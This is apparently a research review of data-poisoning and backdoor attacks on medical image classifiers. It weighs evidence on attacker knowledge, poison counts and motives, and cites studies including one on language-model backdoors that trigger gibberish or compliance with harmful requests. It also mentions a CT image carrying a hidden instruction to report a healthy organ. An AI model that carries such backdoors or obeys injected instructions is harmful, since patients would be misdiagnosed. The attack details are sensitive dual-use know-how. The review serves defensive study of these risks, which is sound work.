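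Some of these unknowns protect the hospital more than others. On the small-picture benchmark, Geiping and colleagues' attack succeeded in every run when the victim didn't randomly crop or flip the images, and in 32.5% of runs when the victim did both and the attacker hadn't prepared for it. When the attacker also applied random crops and flips while making the poison, the success rate rose to 91%. The attacker needed to know what kind of crops the victim would use, but not the exact ones. A hospital therefore gains little by keeping a routine step like this secret.

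A fixed crop that the attacker doesn't anticipate may matter more. Suciu and colleagues gave an attacker images of handwritten digits with a three-pixel border missing, while the victim used the full images. The attack appeared to succeed 67% of the time on the attacker's own model but only 3% of the time on the victim's. The attack used adversarial examples, though, and poisoning may tolerate the mismatch better. Private images are harder to allow for than either kind of crop, because the attacker can only substitute similar images, which may not be close enough.

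An attacker who uploads images to a growing archive like ISIC's also can't read the final D while preparing the poison, because other contributors will add to the archive before the hospital downloads it. Someone who alters a mirror can read the whole copy first, but still doesn't know which images the hospital will drop or what it will add.

Assuming the attacker has full knowledge is therefore sensible when testing a safeguard, but it assumes too much when judging how likely an attack is to work. To judge that, researchers should prepare the poison with a model trained on different images than the victim's model.

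## What happens when the attacker sees only part of the training data?

An attacker who has only part of the training data usually succeeds less often, but the drop depends on the attack and on which part is missing. Images of many classes from another source can help an attacker more than images of a single class from the victim's own source. Some clean-label attacks need examples of only one class. Most of the direct evidence comes from everyday photographs, faces, traffic signs and satellite images, and may not apply to skin images.

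### Three limits on the attacker

Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-World Scenarios*, describe a victim much like the hospital in the running example. The victim has a small private dataset and adds public images from several sources, one of which an attacker has poisoned. The attacker can't see the private images and knows nothing about the victim's model or training procedure. The researchers tested three limits on such an attacker:

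- **Number:** the attacker has images of every class, of the same kind as everyone else's, but only a few of them.
- **Class:** the attacker has images from only some of the classes.
- **Domain:** the attacker has images of the right classes, but from a different source than the rest of the training data.

If the attacker has images from only one class and it is the target class, the poisoned images keep their correct labels, which makes this a clean-label attack. With any other class, the attacker has to give the images false labels.

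In their first experiments, Li and colleagues trained the VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, a benchmark with 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. They tested three triggers. The first was a two-by-two-pixel patch in the style of BadNets. The second, called Blended, mixed 15% of an unrelated picture into each poisoned image. The third was a faint pattern computed from a model already trained on the victim's whole training set. To test the domain limit, they took the poisoned images from ImageNet and tried the trigger on CIFAR-10 pictures.

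All three limits reduced the attack success rate. Blended's rate fell the most, although without the limits it had worked about as well as the patch. In a later test of the class limit, researchers poisoned 5% of the images, or about 52, in a training set of 1,050 satellite images in 21 classes. When the poisoned images came from all classes, the patch worked on 91.6% of triggered test images and Blended on 79.8%. When they came from a single class and had false labels, the patch worked on 69.2% and Blended on 32.9%.

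Li and colleagues use "access" to mean both reading data and altering them, and the difference matters for a public archive. A fixed patch with false labels requires no knowledge of the training data, so the patch attack's fall to 69.2% can't be due to the attacker not knowing the data. It happened because the attacker could put the patch on only one kind of image.

Someone who alters a mirror of a public archive doesn't face this limit, because the mirror has images of every diagnosis. Someone who uploads images might face it, because they need new photographs; uploading the archive's own images again would create duplicates. A contributor whose own collection covers a single diagnosis is therefore in the position that Li and colleagues tested, even with access to the whole archive.

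Seeing the training data did help with the third trigger, which still worked fairly well when the attacker had few poisoned images. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model used to make the trigger, which was trained on the full training set. They included this trigger only for comparison, since their attacker couldn't have trained such a model. The hospital's attacker could come close to training one, because 25,000 of the 30,000 images are available to download.

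### Why ordinary image features get in the way

Li and colleagues attribute these losses to what they call entanglement. A network uses every feature that helps it predict the label, so it learns the trigger together with the ordinary features of the poisoned images. The trigger then works less well on images whose ordinary features are different.

Suppose the hospital's attacker adds a pattern to 100 photographs and labels them benign. If the photographs show many kinds of lesion, the pattern is the only thing they share, so the model learns to connect it with "benign". If they all show one rare cancer, the model may learn to connect "benign" with the pattern only when that cancer is also present. The attack may then fail on a melanoma, which would have the pattern but not the features of the rare cancer.

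The clean-label case is harder still. If all 100 photographs show harmless moles, the model can predict their labels from the moles alone, as it learns to do from thousands of unaltered photographs, so learning the pattern adds little to its accuracy in training.

The experiments fit this account. With 1,000 poisoned images in each case, the attack worked best when the images came from all classes, less well when they came from one class with false labels, and worst when they came from one class with correct labels. The patch also held up better than Blended, whose trigger looks more like ordinary image content. Li and colleagues also show explanation maps in which the poisoned model responds to different regions of images that carry the same trigger. These maps are suggestive, but they don't measure how much of the loss is due to entanglement.

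Li and colleagues propose a second factor, the variety of the poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who used only ImageNet images, which covered a range of subjects, did consistently better than one who had CIFAR-10 images of a single class and gave them false labels. If the same holds for skin images, an attacker with photographs of many diagnoses from an unrelated clinic might do better than one with many photographs of a single diagnosis from a clinic the hospital uses.

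### Replacing the missing data with a general model

Li and colleagues then tried to make up for the missing data with CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and text from the web. CLIP can score how well an image matches a phrase such as "a photo of a frog", so an attacker can use it without having any of the victim's images.

They used CLIP to weaken the ordinary features of the poisoned images and to design stronger triggers. To weaken the features, they changed each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 until CLIP rated the image about equally similar to every class. This leaves the victim's model with less to learn from apart from the trigger. One of the stronger triggers made CLIP more likely to assign any image to the target class. Another made CLIP's internal representations of images with the trigger similar to one another and different from those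 of the original images.

When the attacker's only limitation was a shortage of images, the two new CLIP triggers succeeded 98.4% and 98.8% of the time on CIFAR-100, a benchmark like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. The patch succeeded 87.8% of the time and Blended 82.5%. These tests used 750 poisoned images, or 1.5% of the training set, and clean accuracy barely changed.

CLIP helped much less with clean-label attacks by an attacker who had only the target class. In one CIFAR-100 test, weakening the ordinary features more than doubled every trigger's success rate, but the rates had been very low, and Li and colleagues still describe the results as poor. Success rates rose much further when they allowed pixel changes of up to 16 out of 255, but the changes were easier to see.

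The satellite test uses images unlike most of those CLIP was trained on. The table gives attack success rates for the two older triggers.

| Poisoned images | Patch | Blended |
|---|---|---|
| From all classes | 91.6% | 79.8% |
| From one class | 69.2% | 32.9% |
| From one class, features weakened with CLIP | 66.1% | 33.8% |
| From one class, features weakened with a satellite-image version of CLIP | 83.7% | 52.6% |

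With the same limit on pixel changes as before, CLIP made almost no difference for Blended and slightly reduced the patch's success. A version of CLIP that other developers had trained further on satellite images recovered more than half of the success the patch had lost and somewhat less than half of what Blended had lost. An attacker with one class did best, at 86.5%, by combining a trigger designed with the satellite model and images weakened with the same model.

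Li and colleagues warn that CLIP may suit medical images poorly for the same reason, and suggest using a medical model such as MedCLIP, but they didn't test this. The satellite results make it plausible that a specialised model would help an attacker. However, dermoscopic images differ from one another more subtly than beaches differ from car parks, and a model that misses those differences could not weaken the right features.

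### Narcissus: examples of one class

The poor clean-label results depend partly on the choice of trigger. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) reports a clean-label attack that needs only target-class examples and unrelated public images of roughly the same kind.

In this attack, the attacker knows what sort of task the victim has, such as recognising faces, but not which classes the victim will use besides the target class. The attacker trains a surrogate model on unrelated images, then briefly on examples of the target class. The attacker uses this model to compute a faint pattern that makes every example of the target class look even more typical of that class, and adds the pattern to a few of those examples without changing their labels. To use the backdoor later, the attacker adds the same pattern, about three times as strong, to the image that the victim's model will classify.

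Earlier clean-label backdoors used an arbitrary pattern, which the model could learn only from the poisoned images. The Narcissus pattern exaggerates features that the model already uses to recognise the class. The poisoned images therefore only have to strengthen an association that the model also learns from the unpoisoned images.

Images from one class can be enough because Zeng and colleagues aim for the middle of that class, and its examples show where the middle is. The other classes matter much less. They would matter more to an attacker who wanted to move an image just across the boundary between two classes, because the boundary's location depends on the images on both sides. The surrogate model must still represent images in a similar way to the victim's model, and the unrelated images serve that purpose.

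Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, PubFig (a set of celebrity faces), and Tiny-ImageNet (a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes). The last two columns show how older attacks did with the same number of poisoned images.

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Narcissus | Best older clean-label attack | Patch with false labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 of 50,000 (0.05%) | 97.4% | 6.0% | 88.1% |
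| PubFig | 3 of 12,454 (0.024%) | 99.9% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 50 of 100,000 (0.05%) | 85.8% | 4.0% | 0.4% |

Clean accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of an unpoisoned model's. Some of the older clean-label attacks in the comparison used models trained on all the victim's classes, so on these datasets a better trigger helped the attacker more than more data did. The attack also worked when the surrogate and the victim's model had different designs, and its lowest success rate across nine combinations of three networks was 82%.

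The attacker in these experiments was still fairly well informed. The examples that Zeng and colleagues describe as "representative" appear to come from the victim's own training set. They also chose unrelated images that suited the task, such as a different collection of celebrity faces for PubFig. An attacker with photographs of the right disease from a different camera would know less about the training data, and the results don't show how much that would affect the attack.

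The pattern is also stronger than those in some other clean-label attacks. In the poisoned images, it changes pixel values by up to 16 out of 255, twice the limit that Schwarzschild and colleagues set. When the attacker uses the backdoor, the change is up to 48. With a limit of 2 in the poisoned images, success on CIFAR-10 fell to about 31%. A detector of fine-grained artefacts caught every image in its test that carried the original pattern. Zeng and colleagues made a smoother version that was harder to detect, but its reported success rate of 90% was at a poisoning rate of 0.8%, sixteen times the original rate.

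It is hard to predict how well the attack would work on a melanoma classifier. The authors suggest that PubFig was easy partly because faces are all alike, which leaves more room for a pattern that strongly indicates one person. Dermoscopic images are also fairly alike, but "benign" is a broader class than "bird" or "Miley Cyrus". It covers ordinary moles and several other kinds of growth, and there may be no single pattern that makes all of them look more typical.

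### Wicked Oddities: a supplier with one class

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Wicked Oddities*, consider a supplier who provides all the images of one class and sees none of the other training data. They have in mind projects where each class comes from a different place, such as a plant that grows in only one region. The supplier can't change labels and doesn't know the other classes or the victim's model.

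The method uses existing triggers and changes only which images are poisoned. The victim's model can learn the label of a typical image from its ordinary features, without relying on the trigger, but when an image is unusual for its class, the trigger is easier to learn from. This is the reasoning of the entanglement account, applied to single images.

The supplier can find unusual images without seeing the other classes by using a public model already trained on other pictures. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, and the supplier measures the average distance from each list to its 50 nearest neighbours in the class. The images with the largest average distance are the unusual ones. Nguyen and colleagues also tried training a surrogate model to tell the class apart from unrelated pictures, and choosing the images that were hardest for it to classify.

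In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the attacker poisoned 250 images, which is 5% of the target class and 0.5% of the training set. Against a ResNet-18, a BadNets patch succeeded 31% of the time when those images were chosen at random and 90% of the time when the most unusual images were chosen. Choosing the most unusual images also raised the success rate of the Blended attack from 29% to 48%, and that of a trigger made of faint stripes from 50% to 82%.

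The gains were much smaller on a set of German traffic signs, which look unlike the pictures used to train the public models. The patch never succeeded more than about 21% of the time, even when the researchers poisoned a fifth of the target class. For the other two triggers, the best way of choosing images usually added between 2 and 11 percentage points. Against a second network, choosing images with one of the surrogate models did worse than choosing them at random. As with CLIP, a general model was a poorer substitute for the missing data when the images differed from those it was trained on.

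In a medical archive, this method could also make the poisoned images easier to notice, at least where reviewers look for images that seem out of place, as they did for ISIC's 2020 set. If a general model scores an image as unusual for its class, a dermatologist may well find it unusual too, even though its label is correct. Nobody in these experiments put the chosen images through such a review.

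### The medical evidence

The closest medical result concerns skin cancer, but the attacker alters a model component rather than the training data. In *Modular Learning Component Attacks*, Zhang, Ji and Wang (2017) study developers who download a trained feature extractor and add their own classifier to it. The attacker publishes an altered extractor that makes the finished system misdiagnose one chosen patient. The attacker has some of the developer's training data but knows nothing about the classifier or how the developer will train it.

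In a skin cancer screening system, the attack caused the intended misdiagnosis in every case. It changed a small share of the extractor's weights, each by less than 0.001. Zhang and colleagues trained a stand-in classifier on the attacker's data to decide which weights to change, because the features were too complex to simply compare class averages. They found that the stand-in's exact design hardly mattered.

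They also measured how much extra data helped the attacker in a second system, which predicts diagnoses from hospital records. The developer trained this system on the records of about 4,500 patients. When the attacker had 100 of these patients' records, or 2.2%, the attack's success rate ranged from 55% to 91%, depending on the disease and the type of classifier. With 1,000 records, or 22%, it ranged from 73% to 94%. According to the paper's text, success improved by less than 10% in all cases, but its table shows one increase of 24 percentage points, so the extra records sometimes helped the attacker considerably.

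The attack on the records system needed few records because it used them mainly to compute an average for each class, and 100 patients can give a fair estimate of an average. This supports the idea that an attacker may need only a summary of the training data. But the attacker also controlled the extractor's weights directly, which someone who contributes images can't do. The 100% figure for skin cancer therefore doesn't show that an attacker with a few of the hospital's images could poison its model through an archive.

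Hanif and colleagues, whose *BAPLe* experiments planted a backdoor through a short trained prompt, argue that the scarcity of medical images hinders ordinary backdoor attacks, which need a lot of extra data to retrain a model. This is reasonable for rare scans or records that a hospital keeps to itself, but less so for skin images, since anyone can get more than half a million from the ISIC Archive.

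An attacker in medical federated learning also sees only part of the data, because several hospitals train a shared model without exchanging images. But Li and colleagues point out that a dishonest participant also controls its own training, can alter the weights it sends to the others, and can change its approach from one round to the next. A contributor to an archive can do none of this after uploading the images. A successful attack in federated learning is therefore poor evidence of what an archive contributor could achieve with the same images.

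The other medical poisoning experiments described earlier don't answer this question either, because in nearly all of them the researchers had the whole training set. To test it directly, researchers could train the victim's model on archive images plus a private collection, and compare poison prepared without the private images to poison prepared with the full training set.

### What the hospital's private images hide

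The attacker in the running example can see far more data than the attackers in these studies. The 25,000 public images show what each diagnosis looks like, how common it is, and which images are unusual for their class. The attacker can also train a surrogate model on them, so general models such as CLIP matter less here than in the experiments.

The 5,000 private images are only a sixth of the training set, but they come from the hospital's own cameras and patients, as will the photographs the finished model is used on. The attacker can add a trigger only to archive images but needs it to work on hospital images. This is a mild form of the domain limit, because two collections of skin photographs probably differ less than ImageNet and CIFAR-10 do, unless the hospital uses a very different camera or treats patients who are rare in the archive.

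A backdoor with a fixed trigger and false labels should therefore work almost as well when the attacker can't see the private images. The attacker doesn't use them to prepare the poison, and can take a variety of lesions from the public images if the attack goes through a mirror.

A clean-label backdoor like Narcissus would also lose little effectiveness if the target class is "benign". The archive has thousands of benign images to use as examples, and the attacker doesn't need to know much about the melanomas. Choosing unusual images is slightly less reliable, because a kind of mole that is rare in the archive might be common at the hospital, and the model would then learn to recognise it without the trigger.

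The private images are a greater obstacle to an attack on one chosen patient, because feature collision and gradient matching both start from that patient's photograph. If the patient attends this hospital, the photograph is probably in records that the attacker can't read.

An attacker who targets a small group of patients, or who selects the most damaging images to mislabel, can badly misjudge the training set. Suppose the public images include 50 melanomas on dark skin, and the attacker adds 100 more labelled "benign". From the public data, the false labels appear to outnumber the true ones by two to one. But if the hospital has another 150 such melanomas among its private images, the training set contains 200 true labels and 100 false ones. The private images make up the same sixth of the training set in both cases, but they include three quarters of the correctly labelled melanomas on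 dark skin.

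## Does success depend on the number of poisoned images or on their share?

The answer depends on the attack. When an attacker uses false labels to teach the model a fixed trigger, the number of poisoned images seems to matter more than their share, at least above some minimum. When an attacker uses correctly labelled images to cause an error on one chosen photograph, adding clean images can make the same number of poisoned ones much less effective. None of the medical experiments described earlier varied the size of the training set to test this.

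The attacker has poisoned 100 of the hospital's 30,000 training images, or 0.33%. If the hospital trained on 500,000 images instead, which is most of the public ISIC Archive, the same 100 would make up 0.02%. The attack would work as well as before if only the count matters, but the attacker would need about 1,667 poisoned images to restore the original share if only the share matters.

### The claim that 100 to 500 samples are enough

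In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, a threat analysis that draws on 41 security studies, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) write that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can put a backdoor into a health care model "regardless of total dataset size". They build hypothetical attack scenarios on that figure but ran no attacks of their own, so the claim depends on the studies they cite.

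Their most specific claim about images is that a convolutional network, the family that includes ResNet and DenseNet, needs about 200 to 400 poisoned images whether it trains on 10,000 images or a million. They cite a 2019 journal version of *BadNets*. The original *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes attacks on classifiers of handwritten digits and traffic signs, in which the attacker trains the model for the victim and may change any part of the training. Neither case study compares a small training set with one of a million images, so *BadNets* shows that the backdoor is possible but not that the required number of poisoned images stays the same as the training set grows.

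The evidence is weaker still for vision transformers, a newer kind of image network. Abtahi and colleagues give a success rate of 65% to 85% with 200 to 400 poisoned images, but they cite a paper from 2018, two years before vision transformers were introduced. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that some ready-made poisoned models reached only 40% to 70% success at a poisoning rate of 1%, and that attacks at lower rates generally failed. The training sets held 50,000 to 100,000 images, so 1% is 500 to 1,000 poisoned images.

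For the general principle, Abtahi and colleagues cite a study of language models and the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues. Their table also refers to ten more studies in an appendix, without matching them to particular rows. The benchmark supports their complaint that a percentage alone is a poor measure of an attack, but not the idea that a fixed count is enough.

### The 250-document study

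The study of language models, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), is much stronger evidence for a constant count. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

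Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens (words or pieces of words). The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

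With 250 documents, the attack succeeded at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack failed with 100 documents, so even this study doesn't support the lower end of the range that Abtahi and colleagues give.

When the model's size stayed fixed, the backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents in the runs with half and double the text. This partly addresses the concern that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could have hidden the diluting effect of the extra text. In a later experiment, Souly and colleagues gave an existing model of 8 billion weights additional training, with a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. They varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, and the number of poisoned examples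 still mattered most.

This doesn't settle the question for image classifiers, partly because a poisoned document is a much larger unit than a poisoned image. A language model learns by predicting each token in turn, so one document gives it hundreds of chances to connect the trigger with gibberish, while a photograph has one label. Anthropic notes in its account of the study that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned web page "could always simply make the webpage bigger".

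The trigger was also a string that ordinary text is unlikely to contain, so adding clean text dilutes the poison but rarely contradicts it. The same may be true of an unusual patch on a skin photograph. But if an attack aims to make a model misclassify one patient's melanoma, correctly labelled images of similar melanomas counteract it. Producing gibberish is also simple to learn, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for more complex behaviour.

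### Image experiments that changed the size of the dataset

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) provides the best evidence from images that an attack needs a roughly constant number of poisoned examples, whatever the size of the training set. Carlini and Terzis trained models like CLIP on pairs of images and captions. They pasted a small patch onto some of the images and gave those images captions describing the attacker's chosen class. They kept the number of poisoned pairs fixed while varying the training set from 50,000 to 3 million pairs.

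With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor was about equally strong at every dataset size, even though the poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned pairs, it stayed strong up to a million pairs and weakened at 2 and 3 million. Carlini and Terzis suggest that above some threshold number of poisoned pairs, an attacker can ignore further growth in the dataset. If so, the threshold seems to rise with the size of the dataset, since 75 poisoned pairs were enough for a million but not for 3 million.

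The study measured the backdoor's strength by how similarly the model represented pairs of patched images, because measuring success directly would have required far more training runs. In a direct test with 300 poisoned pairs in 3 million, the attack worked about half the time. In another test, without a trigger, 3 poisoned pairs in 3 million caused the chosen error in 40% of trials, while 15 in a different set of 15 million, the same share, caused it in 20%. The two datasets also differed in content.

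Schwarzschild and colleagues tested ordinary classifiers, which are closer to the hospital's. They kept the poisoning rate at 1% and increased the training set from 500 images to 50,000, so the number of poisoned images grew from 5 to 500. The success rate of one attack, which surrounds the target's features with those of poisoned images, fell from 100% to 26%, while the success rate of a clean-label backdoor rose from 6% to 92%. These results suggest that neither the share nor the number of poisoned images determines success alone, since both rates changed while the share stayed fixed, and the first attack succeeded less often with a hundred times as many poisoned images.

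Two of their other experiments can be compared at the same poison count. In both, the victim used a fixed feature extractor and trained only the final layer, and the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. One experiment kept the training set at 2,500 images as the poison count grew, while the other kept the poisoning rate at 1%, so its training set grew with the poison count.

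| Attack | 100 poisoned in 2,500 | 100 poisoned in 10,000 | 250 poisoned in 2,500 | 250 poisoned in 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 59% | 23% | 93% | 14% |
| Surrounding the target's features | 38% | 19% | 49% | 2% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 2% | 2% | 10% | 3% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 2% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

The two attacks that target a single image were far less effective when the same number of poisoned images was added to a larger training set. This fits the earlier suggestion that unpoisoned images close to the target can keep the class boundary from moving. The two backdoors worked too rarely in this setting to show much about whether the number or the share matters.

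These results also count against Abtahi and colleagues' explanation for why the number of poisoned samples an attack needs would stay constant as the dataset grows. They reason that a model trained for three to five passes through the data sees 250 poisoned samples a total of 750 to 1,250 times, which they consider enough regardless of the amount of clean data. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks from random weights on 50,000 images for 200 passes, so each network saw the 500 poisoned images a total of 100,000 times. Five of the six attacks still succeeded less than 3% of the time, and the sixth, gradient matching, succeeded 26% of the time.

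### What experiments with a fixed dataset can show

Most poisoning experiments use a training set of one size, so the number and share of poisoned images rise together and their effects can't be separated. These experiments can still show how few poisoned images are enough at that size. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023), the attack worked on 91.8% of images carrying the trigger patch when 50 of the 50,000 training images were poisoned, and on 98.4% when 500 were. The attacker chose images close to the boundary between classes, which helps the attack. Narcissus needed only 25 poisoned images, or 0.05% of the training set, all correctly labeled.

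Many researchers never try amounts this small. Nikulins and colleagues tested only a 10% poisoning rate in their medical experiments. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that attacks on small pictures of digits and clothing succeeded 97% to 100% of the time at poisoning rates from 5% to 20%. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), which tests models that answer questions about images, triggers that did poorly at 1% worked reliably at about 5%.

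A percentage can also refer to different totals. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) separates the poisoned share of one class from the poisoned share of the whole training set. The two can differ widely in medical data, where diseases are often rare. ISIC's 2020 competition set, for example, has 584 melanomas among 33,126 images. If an attacker could add 100 images, they would make up 15% of the melanoma class if labelled "melanoma", but 0.3% of the benign class if labelled "benign". Either way, they would make up 0.3% of the whole set.

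This imbalance may help some attackers. *RPP* (2026) reports, as a preliminary finding, that a backdoor could succeed more than 95% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.3% when the classes were extremely unequal in size. But an attacker who wants the hospital's model to miss cancers needs the "benign" label, so the poisoned images make up a smaller share of their class. For clean-label attacks, even a large share may not be enough. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), two such attacks succeeded 48% and 2% of the time when a tenth of the target class was poisoned, so the researchers poisoned half of it in their main tests.

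### How many poisoned images reach the training set

These counts include only images the victim trains on. Anthropic suggests that attackers were already limited more by the difficulty of getting any material into the training data than by the number of samples they could insert. For an image archive, part of that difficulty is that developers rarely use every image.

If an archive of 500,000 images holds 300 poisoned ones and a developer draws a random tenth of the archive, the sample will contain about 30 poisoned images. The standard deviation is √(300 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 5, so the number will usually be between 20 and 40. An attacker who needs at least 100 poisoned images in the sample would have to place 1,000 in the archive for a roughly even chance, and about 1,170 for a 95% chance.

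If a developer trains on a random 50,000 images from an archive of 500,000 that contains 300 poisoned ones, about 30 of the selected images will be poisoned. The number of poisoned images falls by about nine tenths, but their share stays close to 0.06%, so the draw protects the developer only if the attack's success depends on the number. If large datasets don't dilute poison, then training on a small random part of an archive is safer than training on all of it, though the developer also loses useful images.

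The attacker usually doesn't know how much of the archive a developer will use. Suppose an attack needs 100 poisoned images in the training set, and the developer is equally likely to take half the archive or a tenth, an average of 30%. If the attacker places 333 images, the training set would contain 100 of them on average, but the actual number would be about 167 or about 33, so the attack would fail half the time. To be fairly sure of success, the attacker has to prepare for the smaller sample and get more than 1,000 images through the archive's review.

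Selection can be harder for an attacker to overcome when the developer doesn't pick images individually at random. If the developer picks a tenth of the contributing institutions at random and takes all their images, and the 300 poisoned images came from one institution, there is a 90% chance that none of them get in. Adding more images under the same institution's name wouldn't help, so the attacker would need to work through several institutions. A developer might instead keep only images of lesions recorded as biopsied, which would exclude every poisoned image without a claimed biopsy.

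Schwarzschild and colleagues found a similar obstacle for datasets that developers collect through web searches. In the first 100 Google image results for each of ten everyday subjects, the largest single source supplied between 5 and 14 images. An attacker who alters a mirror of a fixed competition set faces less of an obstacle, because a developer who downloads that copy may well train on nearly all of it.

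## Who would gain from poisoning, and would the effect reach patients?

Most people with a reason to corrupt a medical diagnosis have an easier way to do it than poisoning a public dataset. Someone who wants to commit fraud or harm one patient usually needs control of the image given to the model, and can then change that image directly. Poisoning makes most sense for attackers who want to harm a group of patients whose images they cannot alter. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone maliciously poisoning a public medical image dataset.

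### Fraud and drug approval

Several motives in this literature come from *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018). In its dermatology example, a doctor earns a fee for each procedure, and an insurer uses a model to check the diagnosis before it pays. The doctor adds faint noise to the photographs so the model always gives the diagnosis he wants. In another example, an insurer must pay for eye surgery when a model finds disease, so it adds noise to mildly positive images to reduce the number of operations. Both attacks use adversarial examples rather than poisoning.

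Nwadike and colleagues apply the financial motives to poisoning. They cite an estimate that fraud makes up 3% to 15% of the $3.3 trillion in annual US health care spending, or roughly $100 billion to $500 billion. This estimate is a good reason to expect fraud, but it doesn't show that fraudsters would choose poisoning.

To use a backdoor, the dishonest dermatologist would have to get poisoned images into an archive, wait for the insurer to train a model on them, and then put the trigger into every photograph he submits. Because he takes those photographs himself, he could add adversarial noise to them or submit a picture of someone else's melanoma without waiting. The backdoor's one advantage is that a trigger such as a sticker next to the mole needs no computing, while he would have to compute adversarial noise using the insurer's model or a stand-in. This might appeal to someone who plans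 hundreds of false claims, but he could find out whether the backdoor works only by submitting a false claim.

Drug approval is harder to influence through poisoning. The 2018 paper describes a scenario in which the US Food and Drug Administration requires a model to measure tumours in the chest scans of a drug trial. A company would gain if the model underestimated the tumours of patients who took its drug. If poisoning made the model underestimate every tumour, the comparison group's results would shift too, and the company would lose most of the benefit. It would need a backdoor, with the trigger only in the scans of treated patients. In a blinded trial, the people who handle the scans aren't supposed to know which patients those are. An employee who did know and could edit the scans could make the tumours look smaller without any poisoning.

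### Sabotage

A saboteur who wants to damage a hospital's model doesn't need to control any of the images it analyzes once in use. However, testing would probably reveal a general loss of accuracy, and the hospital would then not use the model. Abtahi and colleagues also mention attackers who want to undermine a competing health care system. Poisoning a public archive is poorly suited to this purpose because it affects everyone who trains on the archive.

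Ordinary cyberattacks do more damage than data poisoning, and do it sooner. Wolfgang Behrends, a journalist who covered the radiology congress ECR 2026 in Vienna, describes a phishing email that forced a county's health service to go back to pen and paper for months.

### Altering the scan instead

An attacker who wants to harm one patient can change that patient's scan. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) describe software that adds or removes signs of lung cancer in a CT scan within milliseconds. In a covert trial break-in, they intercepted and altered scans on a working hospital's network. Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, and a prize-winning screening model were all highly susceptible to the altered scans. *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021) reports that in the blind trial the model misdiagnosed every patient whose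 scan had been altered.

In *Jekyll*, Mangaokar, Pu and colleagues (2021) made a similar tool for chest X-rays and photographs of the retina. It adds signs of a chosen disease while keeping the features that identify the patient. The attacker needs access to one image in the hospital's system, but doesn't need to know who or what will read it. The attacker trains the tool on public medical datasets and needs only read access to them.

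Such changes can also fool a doctor, unlike adversarial noise and most backdoor triggers. Mangaokar and colleagues point out that if an attacker adds noise to a healthy patient's X-ray, a radiologist will still see a healthy patient. In their user study, medical professionals couldn't tell the fake images from real ones.

An attacker may not need a real scan to start from. In a study covered by The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists*, 17 radiologists reviewed 264 X-rays, half of them made by AI. Only 41% of the radiologists noticed AI-generated images without being warned. After a warning, they told real from fake with an average accuracy of 75%. The study's leader gave the example of a fabricated fracture in a lawsuit, which would not require access to training data.

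Some newer systems accept written instructions, which gives an attacker another route. Behrends describes a CT image containing a hidden written instruction to ignore the disease and report a healthy organ.

### Harm to a group of patients

Poisoning has the clearest advantage over simpler attacks when the motive is to harm a group of patients. To do this by altering scans, an attacker would need access to the images of every patient in the group for as long as the attack went on. A poisoned model would repeat the error by itself in every hospital that used it. The attacker wouldn't need a trigger if the model could recognise the group from the image, as it might recognise dark skin in a photograph.

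The attacker would still have to get enough false labels into the archive to outweigh the correct ones, including those in private data that the attacker can't see. The attacker would also have to wait a long time, because a developer has to download the images, train a model, test it and put it into use, and missed cancers may then take months or years to be discovered. The attacker might never learn whether the attack worked. Probably few people have both this motive and this much patience, though a state or an extremist group might.

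### Abtahi and colleagues' eight scenarios

Abtahi and colleagues constructed eight attack scenarios for health care and rated their confidence in each. They rated none "high", which would mean that relevant health care experiments directly support the scenario. "Medium" means that the support comes from similar studies in related fields, and "low" means that the scenario is an extrapolation with significant uncertainty.

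| Scenario | Intended effect | Estimated time to detection | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: insider adds images to a hospital's image store | Pneumonia missed in one demographic group | 6–12 months | Medium |
| A2: insider gives false feedback to a clinical language model | Biased advice on medication | 6–12 months | Medium |
| A3: insider gives false feedback to a scheduling program | Operating-room schedules that favour some providers | 3–6 months | Medium |
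| B1: one hospital corrupts a jointly trained pathology model | Rare cancers misclassified | Over 1 year | Medium |
| B2: fake patients tell scripted stories that AI software records | Corrupted health records, and models trained on them | Over 1 year, or never | Low |
| C1: insider changes historical transplant records | Organs steered to certain centres or groups | 3–5 years | Low |
| C2: insider changes records of past crises | Some groups given lower priority for intensive care | Over 1 year | Low |
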